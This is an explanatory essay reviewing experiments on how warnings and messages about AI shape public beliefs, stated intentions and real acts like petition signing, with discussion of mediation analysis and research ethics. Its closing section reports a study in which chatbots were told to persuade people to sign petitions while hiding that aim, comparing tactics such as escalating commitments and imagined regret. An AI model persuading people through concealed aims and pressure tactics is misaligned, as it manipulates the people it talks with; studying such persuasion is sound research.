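A warning can be told differently without changing the harm it describes, for example by cutting the comparison with nuclear war from the extinction statement. Several experiments have made changes of this kind, varying a warning's tone, whether it had a single victim, whom it cited, or which metaphor explained it. Most of the differences they found were small. Some of the researchers asked people what they intended to do, but none observed what people did.

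### Fear, hope and a mixture

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three articles about AI catastrophe. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a disaster if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only these dangers. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

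People then rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 6 people compared with 27, too large a difference to be due to chance. A campaign that needs a few very worried people may care more about this increase in the highest ratings than about the change in the average.

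The order was different for policy. Roniger asked whether people would support a federal agency that regulated AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not significant. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. This may be because fear alone can make people want a pause, whereas they have little reason to want a regulator unless they think regulation works.

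Roniger also asked people whether they intended to look for more information about AI risks or start a conversation about them in the next six months. Readers of either the fear article or the hope article had stronger intentions than the control group, but she describes the effects as relatively small. Since reading and talking are easy to promise, an article that hardly changes those intentions will probably have less effect on whether people intend to march.

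The study used only one article for each tone, so its results may reflect those particular articles rather than their tone. The articles also differed in content, since the hope article described safety work that the fear article left out. Roniger acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

### Explaining an effect with mediation analysis

Roniger wanted to know whether the articles worked and why, so she asked people how fearful and hopeful they felt, how credible they found the article, and how effective they thought regulation would be. She used their answers in a *mediation analysis*, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate reaction, called the *mediator*, and the part that doesn't.

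The simplest version has two equations. T is 1 for people who read the article and 0 for the control group, M is the mediator (here fear), and Y is the outcome (here support for a pause):

M = i₁ + aT + error

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + error

The number a is how much the article raises fear. The number b is how much support differs between two people in the same arm whose fear differs by one point. The part of the effect that passes through fear is a × b, and c′ is what remains, so

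total effect = c′ + (a × b)

Suppose an article raises fear by 1.5 points, and each additional point of fear is associated with 0.2 points more support for a pause. Fear then accounts for 0.3 points of the article's effect on support. If the total effect is 0.4 points, the other 0.1 comes from something else.

A message can also affect people in ways that work against each other. In Roniger's analysis, the fear article frightened people, which was associated with higher ratings of the risk, but people found it less credible, which was associated with lower ratings. Support for regulation was higher among people who felt more fear and among those who thought regulation would be effective. The hope article did more to persuade people that regulation would be effective, which could explain why two articles with such different tones led to similar support.

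The computer chose who read which article, so the estimates of a and of the total effect are as reliable as in any other trial. The estimate of b is less reliable because nobody assigned people to be frightened, and frightened and calm readers may have differed before they read anything. The link between anger and willingness to act in Social Change Lab's trial has the same weakness. Perceived effectiveness is even harder to interpret, because people who already want a regulator will tend to say that regulation works. In that case b would be positive even if persuading people that regulation works did not increase their support for a regulator.

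Researchers could get better evidence by randomising something that changes the mediator. They might write a frightening and a calm account of the danger, then add a passage to half the copies of each explaining how regulation made flying safer. If the passage raised support for an AI regulator in both versions, campaigners could use it with either tone.

### One victim or a statistic

People often give more to help one identified person than to help many people described by a statistic. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. Tabi Ward tested for something similar in people's concern about AI for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues describe the work in a LessWrong post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*.

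Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

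Concern rose after both kinds of story, though the study had no control group. The two versions can still be compared with each other. Concern was 0.06 points lower among people who read the statistics (b = −0.06, p = 0.016), as if 6 in every 100 readers had rated their concern one point lower. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.11 points. Because each risk had both versions, the result depends less on one well-written text than Roniger's does.

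People rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and vividness accounted for 0.04 points of the 0.06-point effect in the mediation analysis. A second possible mediator, how controllable the risk seemed, accounted for almost none of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness fully explains the effect, because the remaining 0.02 points were not statistically significant. But that remainder could be as large as 0.07 points, more than the whole effect.

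Vividness also wasn't randomised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an individual victim raises vividness by half a point and that each point of vividness goes with 0.08 points more concern. Multiplying these gives the 0.04. But imaginative people may find any story more vivid and also worry more. If that explains half of the 0.08, only 0.02 points of the effect come from vividness, and the other 0.04 come from something else about the victim, such as sympathy. The total is 0.06 either way, because it is measured by comparing randomly assigned groups. Campaigners therefore have better evidence for writing about one victim than for the post's broader advice to be vivid.

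This advice is hard to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet. But the most compelling story in the study was about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. So a writer can apparently invent a victim and still hold readers' attention, at least when people can picture the weapon.

One commenter on the post doubted that the result applies to extinction, because making such scenarios specific seemed to backfire. *The As-If Machine* (2026) gives that doubt some support from outside AI risk. It tested personalised, AI-written scenarios about two long-term risks, one involving science funding and the other satellite disruption. The scenarios made both risks feel close but changed attitudes less reliably. Specific details made the scenarios more concrete but also gave people more to dispute.

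Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and people's comments in that study referred to their existing views about twice as often (13.7% vs. 6.5%). AI has been in the news constantly, so many people who read a vivid scenario about it may also have settled opinions already.

### "Your income" or "economies everywhere"

Ward's result favours telling people about an individual, but an earlier study seems to favour the opposite. The University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing* describes an experiment that Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd published in 2022. People read that AI's economic effects would hit either "your income" or "economies everywhere". The "economies everywhere" version made AI feel more personally relevant to them.

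The two results are compatible. Ward's participants read about somebody else's misfortune, whereas the Florida participants read a claim about themselves. Readers can check such a claim against what they know of their own job, and many may decide they are safe. That explanation is a guess, but the finding counts against the assumption that a message is more effective the more directly it concerns the reader. Trippenbach and colleagues made a similar assumption to explain why extinction came last in their survey.

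The Florida study also asked whether people intended to share the story. People who found AI more relevant saw greater economic risks in it, and people who saw greater risks were more willing to share it. In the University of Florida's *Study* (2022), a shorter notice about the same paper, the researchers suggest that people share such stories to warn others.

Neither account reports how much more willing people were to share. Kirkpatrick's dissertation, *Communicating Proximity*, reports the same finding and attributes it to the societal version's effects on how close AI's impacts felt and how threatening AI seemed. This is *serial mediation*, in which the message changes one reaction, that reaction changes another, and the second changes the outcome. The indirect effect is the product of the links, so three links of 0.3 each would give an effect of only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

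The trial randomised which version people read, but not how much risk they perceived. An indirect effect also doesn't guarantee that the societal version increased sharing overall. For example, it could have made people see more risk but also bored them, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Good news, bad news and who reports it

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) gives much fuller numbers for intentions. Its 2,142 American participants included a control group that read nothing. The positive message said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. The negative message said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

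People answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows differences from the control group, and "unclear" means the difference was not significant.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI is good for humanity | unclear (+1.8) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | unclear (−4.2) | +5.4 |
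| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use chatbots more in the next six months | unclear (−0.6) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | unclear (−4.1) |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The effect on support was borderline significant. The researchers had predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.027, but a two-sided test would give p = 0.054. Support in the control group was already fairly high, at about 42.

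The fall of 9.3 points in intended chatbot use is the clearest effect on an intention in any of these experiments. But it is less than a twentieth of the 200-point scale, and the same message did not clearly make people less likely to buy a subscription, or less keen on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines. People may have said they would use chatbots less because it seemed the proper answer after reading a paragraph about emissions. None of these intentions is political, so they don't show whether the message would lead people to take political action, such as writing to a representative.

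The two messages differ in subject as well as tone: one is about buildings and the other mostly about chatbots and search engines. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the difference in subject may be why the positive message raised support for heating subsidies so much. The table is therefore a poor guide to whether good or bad news is generally more powerful.

Whether the facts came from a scientist or a news article mattered for only one of the many outcomes. Positive messages from scientists did 9 points better on preference for an AI-enabled fridge (p = 0.036). With so many outcomes, about one such result would be expected by chance.

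That result is weak evidence that messengers don't matter, because the two versions differed by a few words and a news report about energy research is not a very different source from the research itself. A campaign choosing between a general, a trade union leader and a technology executive faces much bigger differences in trust. A better trial would film several well-known people reading the same script.

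### Explanations, metaphors and values

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for advocates from an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems. Its main concern is bias, such as police software that sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods because past arrests were concentrated there. It recommends four kinds of framing:

- *explanations*, such as how people choose the data that AI systems learn from
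- *metaphors*, such as AI "echoing" or "amplifying" society's prejudices
- *issue frames*, which present AI as a matter of social power or social justice
- *values*, above all justice.

The evidence comes from a methods supplement that the FrameWorks Institute published in May 2026. It describes three survey experiments in which 7,867 American adults read one of 32 messages or no message, with about 225 people in each arm. The supplement dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, but also says that focus groups held in August 2023 helped to shape them. Either way, the results are much older than the guide.

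The reported effects are mostly between 2% and 7%, on scores that run from 0 to 100. Two explanations of how much human work goes into AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2%. The amplification metaphor reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4.0%. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by only 1.8% when the echo metaphor referred to a biased society, but by 6.5% when it referred to the interests of powerful people. Both texts used the word "echo", so the claim about power probably accounts for most of the 6.5% increase.

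These outcomes are close to a test of whether people understood the text. Someone who has just read that AI reproduces the bias in its data is likely to agree that AI can be biased, but that doesn't show they now want a law. The surveys also asked whether people supported particular policies and how much a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote, but the supplement reports no results for either question. Because it presents its figures as support for the guide's recommendations, the omission is weak evidence that the messages had little effect on either.

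The supplement also describes no correction for multiple comparisons. Testing 32 messages on five sets of questions gave 160 comparisons, and about eight of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

There is less evidence for the issue frames and values than for the explanations and metaphors. The guide cites interviews in support of the social power frame, and focus groups of 36 people in total in support of the social justice frame. The surveys tested two messages close to the social power frame, about a system "rigged" by the wealthy or by corporations, but the supplement gives no figures for them. The guide also says that the appeal to justice helped people in the experiments see how biased AI harms marginalised communities, but the supplement gives no figures for that either.

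The guide advises advocates to say that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this reassured people who had feared that AI might take over, and they began to talk about AI as something humans control. The institute counts that as a success because it wants people to think about bias, but the same message could work against a campaign about extinction.

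### Small changes of wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested the effect of avoiding words that make AI sound human, without telling readers outright that AI isn't conscious. The 815 American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each participant saw one of two versions. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

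The researchers used *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can give evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of human-like wording for 12 of 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other. The outcomes included views on whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society.

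One flaw in the comparison is that the people left in the two arms may have differed a little. The researchers excluded people who scored badly on a reading test after the articles, which removed 38 of the 200 who read the plain version about language models and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one.

The 97 people in the "Doomsday" arm, who read about catastrophic risks instead, did change their views. They became more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). Surprisingly, after they had read several pages on catastrophe, the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The researchers only compared this arm's answers before and after reading, although they could have used the other arms as a control. Still, chance is a very poor explanation for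 a Bayes factor of 147,000, and the contrast with the other arms suggests that what an article says about AI matters more than whether it uses human-sounding verbs to describe it.

Experts may be harder to move than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts different readings on AI safety. Their favourite was an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The experts' concern about AI risk rose slightly after the readings, but the rise could have been due to chance.

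## How much do stated intentions say about taking part?

Most of the evidence about action from these experiments comes from stated intentions. Social Change Lab offered its participants a real petition, but there is no public breakdown of the signatures by arm. Campaigners therefore have to judge how many of the people who say they would join a campaign group, just after reading a paragraph about AI, would actually do so.

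### Why people promise more than they do

People tend to give answers that make them look good, even to a stranger on the phone. Survey researchers call this *social desirability bias*. *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* (Rogers) describes two studies in which callers asked Americans whether they would vote. Most of those who said yes did not vote. The callers could partly tell which ones, because they picked up nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. So some people probably knew they wouldn't vote when they said they would.

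Participants also guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to oblige, which is known as a *demand effect*. Someone who reads about autonomous weapons and is then asked whether they would sign a petition against them can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Someone in the control group who read about gardening has far fewer clues. Demand effects can therefore make even a useless message look effective.

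Saying yes in a survey also takes little time and no money. People may think about the cause when they answer and forget that going on a march would take up a Saturday and require a train fare.

People who sincerely intend to take part sometimes don't, because they forget, a child falls ill, or nobody tells them where the march starts. Such obstacles are the one cause of inaction that a campaign can do something about after people have said they will take part, for example by getting them to decide in advance when and where they will act.

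### When the ranking survives

Overstatement does not always spoil a comparison between messages. Leaving aside people who say no and then act, the share who join a group is

actual share = stated share × follow-through rate

where the follow-through rate is the proportion of people who keep their word. The table gives two invented versions of the same trial. In both, people say the same things, but they act differently.

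| Arm | Say they will join | Join, if follow-through is equal | Join, if follow-through differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Jobs | 30% | 6% | 7% |
| Weapons | 40% | 8% | 6% |
| Children | 50% | 10% | 5% |

If one in five of the people who say they will take part does so in every arm, stated intentions give the right ranking of messages but make the effects look five times too large. The message about children would seem to add 30 percentage points when it actually adds 6. Stated intentions would then be the better measure for choosing a message, because they need a smaller sample. Detecting the difference between the weapons and jobs messages with 80% power takes about 350 people per arm when 40% and 30% say they will take part, but about 2,550 when the measure is the 8% and 6% who do.

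The ranking of the three messages is reversed in the last column, so a campaigner who relied on stated intentions would pick the worst one. Perhaps the message about children made people feel callous saying no, so many said yes without meaning it.

Stated intentions could also understate a message's advantage if the people it persuades are more likely to follow through. For instance, if people angry about data centres find it easier to act than people alarmed by autonomous weapons, the environmental message's lead in the British trial could be larger in actions than in intentions. A trial that measures only intentions can't show whether they overstate such a lead, understate it or reflect it accurately.

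### How far a change in intention carries

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intentions account for 28% (0.53²) of the variation in what people do. But this figure compares people whose intentions already differ, whereas a message trial depends on how much behaviour changes when a message strengthens people's intentions.

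Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a control group. In each, the treatment significantly strengthened people's intentions, and the researchers then compared the two groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

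The effect on action was a little over half as large as the effect on intentions. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention to act than 75% of the control group, and took more action than 64% of it.

That fraction is only a rough guide. Webb and Sheeran included only experiments in which intentions had clearly risen. Some of those rises were probably overestimated by chance, which would make the drop from intention to behaviour look too steep. But some treatments may have changed behaviour by another route, such as teaching people how to act, in which case the change in intention explains less of the change in behaviour. McDermott also points to a later meta-analysis, by Rhodes and Dickau in 2012, with contrasting results. Ten years after the original paper, Sheeran and Webb (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* and concluded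 that changing intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

Webb and Sheeran also found that the link between intention and behaviour varied with the kind of treatment and the study's methods. Follow-through may therefore differ across arms, although messages of the same length about the same technology probably differ less than the treatments in 47 unrelated experiments.

A paragraph about AI is also likely to move intentions much less than those treatments did. If it moves them by d = 0.10 and the same fraction carries over to behaviour, behaviour changes by about d = 0.055. A trial would need about 1,570 people per arm to detect the change in intention and about 5,200 to detect the change in behaviour.

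### What voters said and what they did

Voting is the easiest political act to check against people's stated intentions, because American states keep public records of who voted. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) matched these records to 29,403 interviews conducted before three elections.

| | 2008 presidential election | 2009 New Jersey election | 2011 Wisconsin recall elections |
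|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would vote, but did not | 13% | 54% | 17% |
| Said they would not vote, but did | 54% | 29% | 40% |
| Voted, among people who said yes but had missed the last two comparable elections | 65% | 40% | 56% |
| Voted, among people who said no but had voted in both | 76% | 66% | 82% |

Broken promises to vote were most common in New Jersey. The callers there said they were calling to encourage people to vote, so it was clear which answer they wanted. But they had also chosen Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, and a state election draws fewer voters than a presidential one. The demand effect may therefore explain only part of the difference.

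People who said they would not vote but then voted are more surprising. Some may have wanted to end the call, since the interview stopped after that answer in the 2008 surveys. Others may have been expressing disgust with politics, or a friend or a campaign may have persuaded them later.

In all three elections, regular voters who said they would stay at home were more likely to vote than irregular voters who said they would turn out (bottom two rows), though the groups of regular voters who said no were small, between 70 and 122 people. In 2008, stated intentions, together with age and gender, explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout. Past voting explained 10.8% with the same adjustments, and intentions and past voting together explained 12.3%.

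Reminding people of their voting record did not make their predictions more accurate. In Wisconsin, the callers asked a random half of the sample whether they had voted in April before asking whether they would vote in the coming election. In this half, 80.4% predicted their own behaviour correctly, compared with 80.3% of those who made the prediction first.

An AI trial could estimate a message's effect on behaviour more precisely by asking people beforehand about petitions they have signed and protests they have attended, then adjusting for their answers. Past activism can't replace the behavioural outcome, however, because a message can't change what people did before they saw it.

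Black, younger and non-partisan people were more likely than others to say they would vote and then not vote. A message that appeals especially to young people could therefore raise stated intentions more than it raises action, even if it doesn't lead anyone to exaggerate more than usual.

These figures show how many people do what they said they would, but not how a message changes that. Still, voting is a very favourable case for following through, because it has a fixed date and a polling station nearby, and everyone knows how to do it. Joining a campaign about AI has none of these advantages, so the gap between intention and action is probably wider there.

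### A ladder of acts

Researchers can narrow the gap by asking for something more demanding than a click. The table lists six outcomes, roughly in order of how much they resemble political participation. The last column gives the number of people needed in each arm for 80% power to detect a message that raises the share who act by a fifth, for example from 25% to 30%. The shares for the petition, the bonus and the task are close to those in two experiments described below, and the other three are guesses.

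| Act | Cost to the participant | How researchers verify it | Share who act without the message | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking "I would sign" | nothing | they can't | 50% | 380 |
| Completing a petition with name and email | a minute and some privacy | the submitted form, or a confirmation email | 25% | 1,250 |
| Giving up bonus money | part of their pay | the payment record | 45% | 480 |
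| Doing a tedious task for the cause | several minutes of boredom | a log of the items completed | 70% | 140 |
| Joining a group | continuing contact, perhaps a fee | the group's membership list | 5% | 8,100 |
| Turning up | hours, travel and being seen | an observer or a register | 1% | 43,000 |

The last two rows show why almost nobody runs message trials on attendance. Their figures are probably optimistic, because a short text that makes people a fifth more likely to sign may not make them a fifth more likely to give up a Saturday to attend.

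Of the actions that leave a record, signing a petition takes the least effort. People can sign with an invented name, and a confirmation email catches some of these signatures but also loses people who never open it. Sharing a petition is different from signing it. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes an observational study of X in which outrage helped petitions spread but did not always bring signatures. This is another reason to be cautious about the link between anger and willingness to act in Social Change Lab's trial.

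Donating money in a study can be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, Lee and Hsieh (2013) gave Americans a one-in-ten chance of a $5 bonus and asked how much of it they would pass to a charity if they won. The bonus was worth 50 cents on average, and 56% agreed to give some of it away. Such donations also depend on how participants feel about the charity, which matters if they have never heard of any group that works on AI.

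Köbrich León, Picard and Schobin (2024), in *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, asked Germans to help build an app that estimates the climate impact of meals. The tedious task was to sort 30 photographs of food by the kind of meat or other animal product in them, with up to ten seconds for each. About 70% of people did at least some of it, and most of those finished. Far fewer signed the petition that followed, presumably because people in a paid survey are used to dull tasks and less used to giving their name and address.

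In the first of their three studies, 5,492 people read one of four articles before the task. One article was on an unrelated subject, and another described the photo project neutrally. The other two added a paragraph to the neutral text, either praising people who help the planet or condemning those who do nothing. In a pilot study, the praise had made people feel prouder and more determined, and the condemnation had made them feel more guilt and shame. Those results alone would have suggested that both messages worked, but neither paragraph got more people to do the task. The estimated share who did it was about 2 percentage points lower with each paragraph than with the neutral article, and the margins of error allow for a gain of at most about one point.

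The layout of the page mattered far more. Köbrich León and colleagues randomly varied how conspicuous the buttons for accepting and quitting the task were. The layout that made taking part easier raised participation by 37 points. A slightly clearer "sign" button in one arm of an AI trial could make a bigger difference than any message in this literature.

Measuring real acts inside a survey doesn't remove demand effects either. A participant who signs a petition on the page after a warning may still be trying to please the researcher. To make the connection less obvious, Köbrich León and colleagues put two dull, unrelated exercises between the photographs and the petition. An AI trial could put similar exercises between the message and the petition, or send the petition a week later.

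*Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* used the strongest measure of taking part, observed attendance. A member of the research team joined two Californian climate groups and recorded which participants came to their online events over three months. This is much better evidence than asking people whether they went, but it takes months and depends on groups willing to cooperate. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (2026) reports that its programme raised advocacy, activism and civic participation. Activism rose more among people who came to believe more strongly that grassroots efforts can change a whole system. The study found no such link for advocacy or civic participation, though it may have lacked the statistical power to detect one.

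### Does signing lead to more action, or replace it?

A petition helps a campaign more if people who sign go on to do other things. Critics of online activism fear that people will sign and do nothing more, which they call *slacktivism*. One proposed explanation is *moral licensing*, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to skip the next one. Jung, Dai and Albarracin (2023) discuss this in a review, and add that people who support a cause only loosely online may not feel accountable to anyone. Research on consistency suggests the opposite. People who have agreed to a small request often agree to a larger one, perhaps because they now see themselves as supporters.

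Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, argued that whether token support leads to further action depends on whether other people see it. On this account, someone who wears a pin in public has already made a good impression and has less reason to do more, while someone who gets the pin in an envelope is left with a private sense of their own values. The paper became a standard reference for the claim that token support does harm. But Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, point out that in two of the 2014 paper's studies, people who had given token support did not do significantly less afterwards than people who had given none. A difference between public and private support doesn't show that public support is worse than no support.

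Lee and Hsieh's experiment seems to favour consistency. Shortly after a 2012 mass shooting in Colorado, they invited people to sign a real petition on the White House website for or against a ban on assault rifles, depending on their views. Among signers, 63% donated part of their bonus to a charity on the same side of the gun debate, compared with 46% of a control group that read the petition without being invited to sign.

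The signers had chosen to sign, however, so they may already have been more generous or more committed. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for age, attitudes and past donations, but this accounts only for the differences they measured. A fairer comparison includes everyone who received the invitation, whether or not they signed. Of these 266 people, 147 (55%) gave, which shrinks the gap with the control group to 9 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Across both kinds of charity, people who received the invitation gave more on average, $1.25 against $0.98. Signing was not associated with a stronger intention to join protests.

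A laboratory experiment in Singapore had the opposite result. *The moral license of a click* randomly assigned 193 people to sign an online petition publicly, privately or not at all. Those who signed were half as likely to donate to the cause from their payment of 10 Singapore dollars, according to Nanyang Technological University's *Signing online petitions dampens donations*. With about 64 people in each group, only a large effect could have been statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than the one reported.

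Moussaoui and colleagues tested whether motives explain the conflict. They had people read a story about either helping someone or making a good impression, then asked them for token support for blood donation. In the first of three studies, students who had read about helping were more likely to volunteer for a campaign if they had accepted a badge. In the third, students who had read about making an impression were less likely to report giving blood if they had written a slogan. Neither result appeared in the other studies, and neither pooled effect (d = 0.31 and d = −0.26) could be distinguished from zero. Of the students who accepted a badge, 68% never wore it.

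The best evidence comes from Köbrich León and colleagues, who wanted to know whether doing the photo task made people more likely to sign a petition afterwards. Comparing people who did the task with people who refused would have repeated the problem of self-selection. Instead they used the random layout of the buttons as an *instrumental variable*, something that pushes people into an act by chance and has no other influence on what they do next. The calculation is roughly

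effect of the task on signing = difference in signing between the layouts / difference in doing the task between the layouts

Of the 10,670 participants, 29% signed the petition, and doing the task did not raise that rate. This was also true when the task was easier and when the petition was about loneliness instead of the climate. If signing had been 2 percentage points higher with the easier layout, the effect among the 37% of people whom the layout swayed would have been about 5 points (2 / 0.37).

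Even this trial could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more, and its token act was sorting photographs. But if a small act for a cause strongly encouraged or discouraged the next one, the trial should have detected it. A campaign can reasonably count what a signature achieves directly, plus a name to contact if the signer agrees, and assume it has little other effect.

The dispute matters less for comparing messages. Suppose a trial offers everyone a petition and then a chance to donate, and one message gets an extra 5% of its readers to sign. If signing made people 16 points more likely to donate, the raw gap between Lee and Hsieh's signers and their control group, the extra signatures would raise the donation rate by only 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 points.

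### The ethics of real acts

Unlike a hypothetical question, a real petition affects people outside the survey, so researchers must take more care with it. Köbrich León and colleagues sent theirs to the Petitions Committee of the German parliament, which must process the petitions it receives. With thousands of signatures at stake, the messages need to be accurate. If participants in one arm of an AI trial read an exaggerated warning, they sign on false grounds, and a correction after the petition is sent comes too late. Researchers should correct any misleading text before people sign, or give them a chance to withdraw their signatures.

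An invented campaign avoids influencing politics but deceives people who meant to help. In their first study, Moussaoui and colleagues had students give a name, an email address and a signature to volunteer for a campaign that did not exist, and told them the truth afterwards. If researchers do this often enough, people on survey panels learn that requests are fake, and acting on a request in a later trial then shows no more commitment than stating an intention.

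Consent is awkward because a full explanation would give away the hypothesis. The German researchers told people at the start that the study was about the role of science in climate change, and explained the rest in a debriefing at the end. Two ethics bodies approved the study. In any such trial, participants also need to know that their pay doesn't depend on signing, because someone who earns €0.60 for ten minutes may worry about displeasing whoever pays them. Lee and Hsieh offered each person a petition that matched their views, which also avoids pressing anyone to sign against their convictions.

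A list of who signed a petition records people's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Researchers need to know how many people signed in each arm, but not who they were. Köbrich León and colleagues kept names and addresses apart from the survey answers, used them only to compile the petition, and deleted them after mailing it. Lee and Hsieh's method left more personal data behind, because everyone, including the control group, had to open an account on the White House's website.

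Attendance is harder to handle because verifying it means matching participants to people at an event. Participants should agree to this beforehand, even though knowing about the check may make some of them more likely to come. Observers will also see people who aren't in the study and should record nothing about them.

Campaign groups that run their own trials will be tempted to send donation appeals to the several hundred new signers, whose email addresses are worth money to them. Signing a petition is not consent to receive those appeals, so the group should ask for consent separately, with a box that is unticked by default.

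## Do the messages that change minds also produce action?

A trial that measures only beliefs helps a campaign group choose a message if the messages that change the most minds also get the most people to act. To check that, researchers have to measure belief and action in the same trial, across several messages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults. The messages came from chatbots and were mostly about causes other than AI risk, such as protecting trees and changing the voting system. The chatbots got many more people to sign petitions, but the approaches that most increased support were different from those that most increased signatures.

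### Chatbots and real petitions

A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions. About four in five participants then had a text conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling or antibiotics. The conversations took seven minutes on average. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it before and after the conversation.

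Participants who then said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click a button to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who completed every step. The table shows the differences from the control group.

| Outcome | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
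| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Share of a bonus given to the organisation | +4.9 points | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for it | +2.3 out of 100 | – |
| Choosing the organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |

The result for clicks is no longer significant when one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The effects on signing are much too large to be due to chance. But they include the effect of simply hearing about the cause, since people in the control group had been talking about something else when the petition appeared.

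Signing rose more in the second experiment, which tested strategies designed to produce action, but more than half of the improvement probably came from something else, such as newer models or different petitions. Both experiments included the same instructions telling the model to argue from facts about the issue, and the effect of those instructions also rose, from about 12 points to 16.

### Facts did more for support than for signatures

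The first experiment had 15 arms, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The model gave facts about the petition's subject, gave facts about the organisation, or followed one of 200 randomly chosen persuasion prompts. Facts about the subject raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But the two raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively.

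The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each arm. In seven of the arms, the model used a single strategy: giving facts about the issue, stirring up emotion, helping people plan when and how they would act, leading them through a series of growing commitments, telling them they were the kind of person who acts on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, or explaining what one person's action achieves. In the eighth, it could use any mix of these.

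The mixture raised signing most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue came last, at 16.2, although they were at or near the top for raising support.

The other seven strategies averaged about 20 points, 4 more than the facts. Given the sample sizes, the standard error of that difference is at most 1.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Luck probably exaggerates the 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies. Pulling the results towards their average, as the model for several texts per harm does, reduces the gap to about 5 points.

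A campaigner who chose the strategy by its effect on support would therefore have lost around 50 signatures per thousand conversations, though even the worst strategy for signing gained about 160.

Facts may have come last because a model that spends seven minutes on evidence about child poverty has less time to ask for a signature or deal with someone's reluctance to give an email address. Facts of another kind might also do better. In a later experiment by largely the same team, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The researchers told an AI model to explain what individual donations achieve. People who had talked to it gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence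 more.

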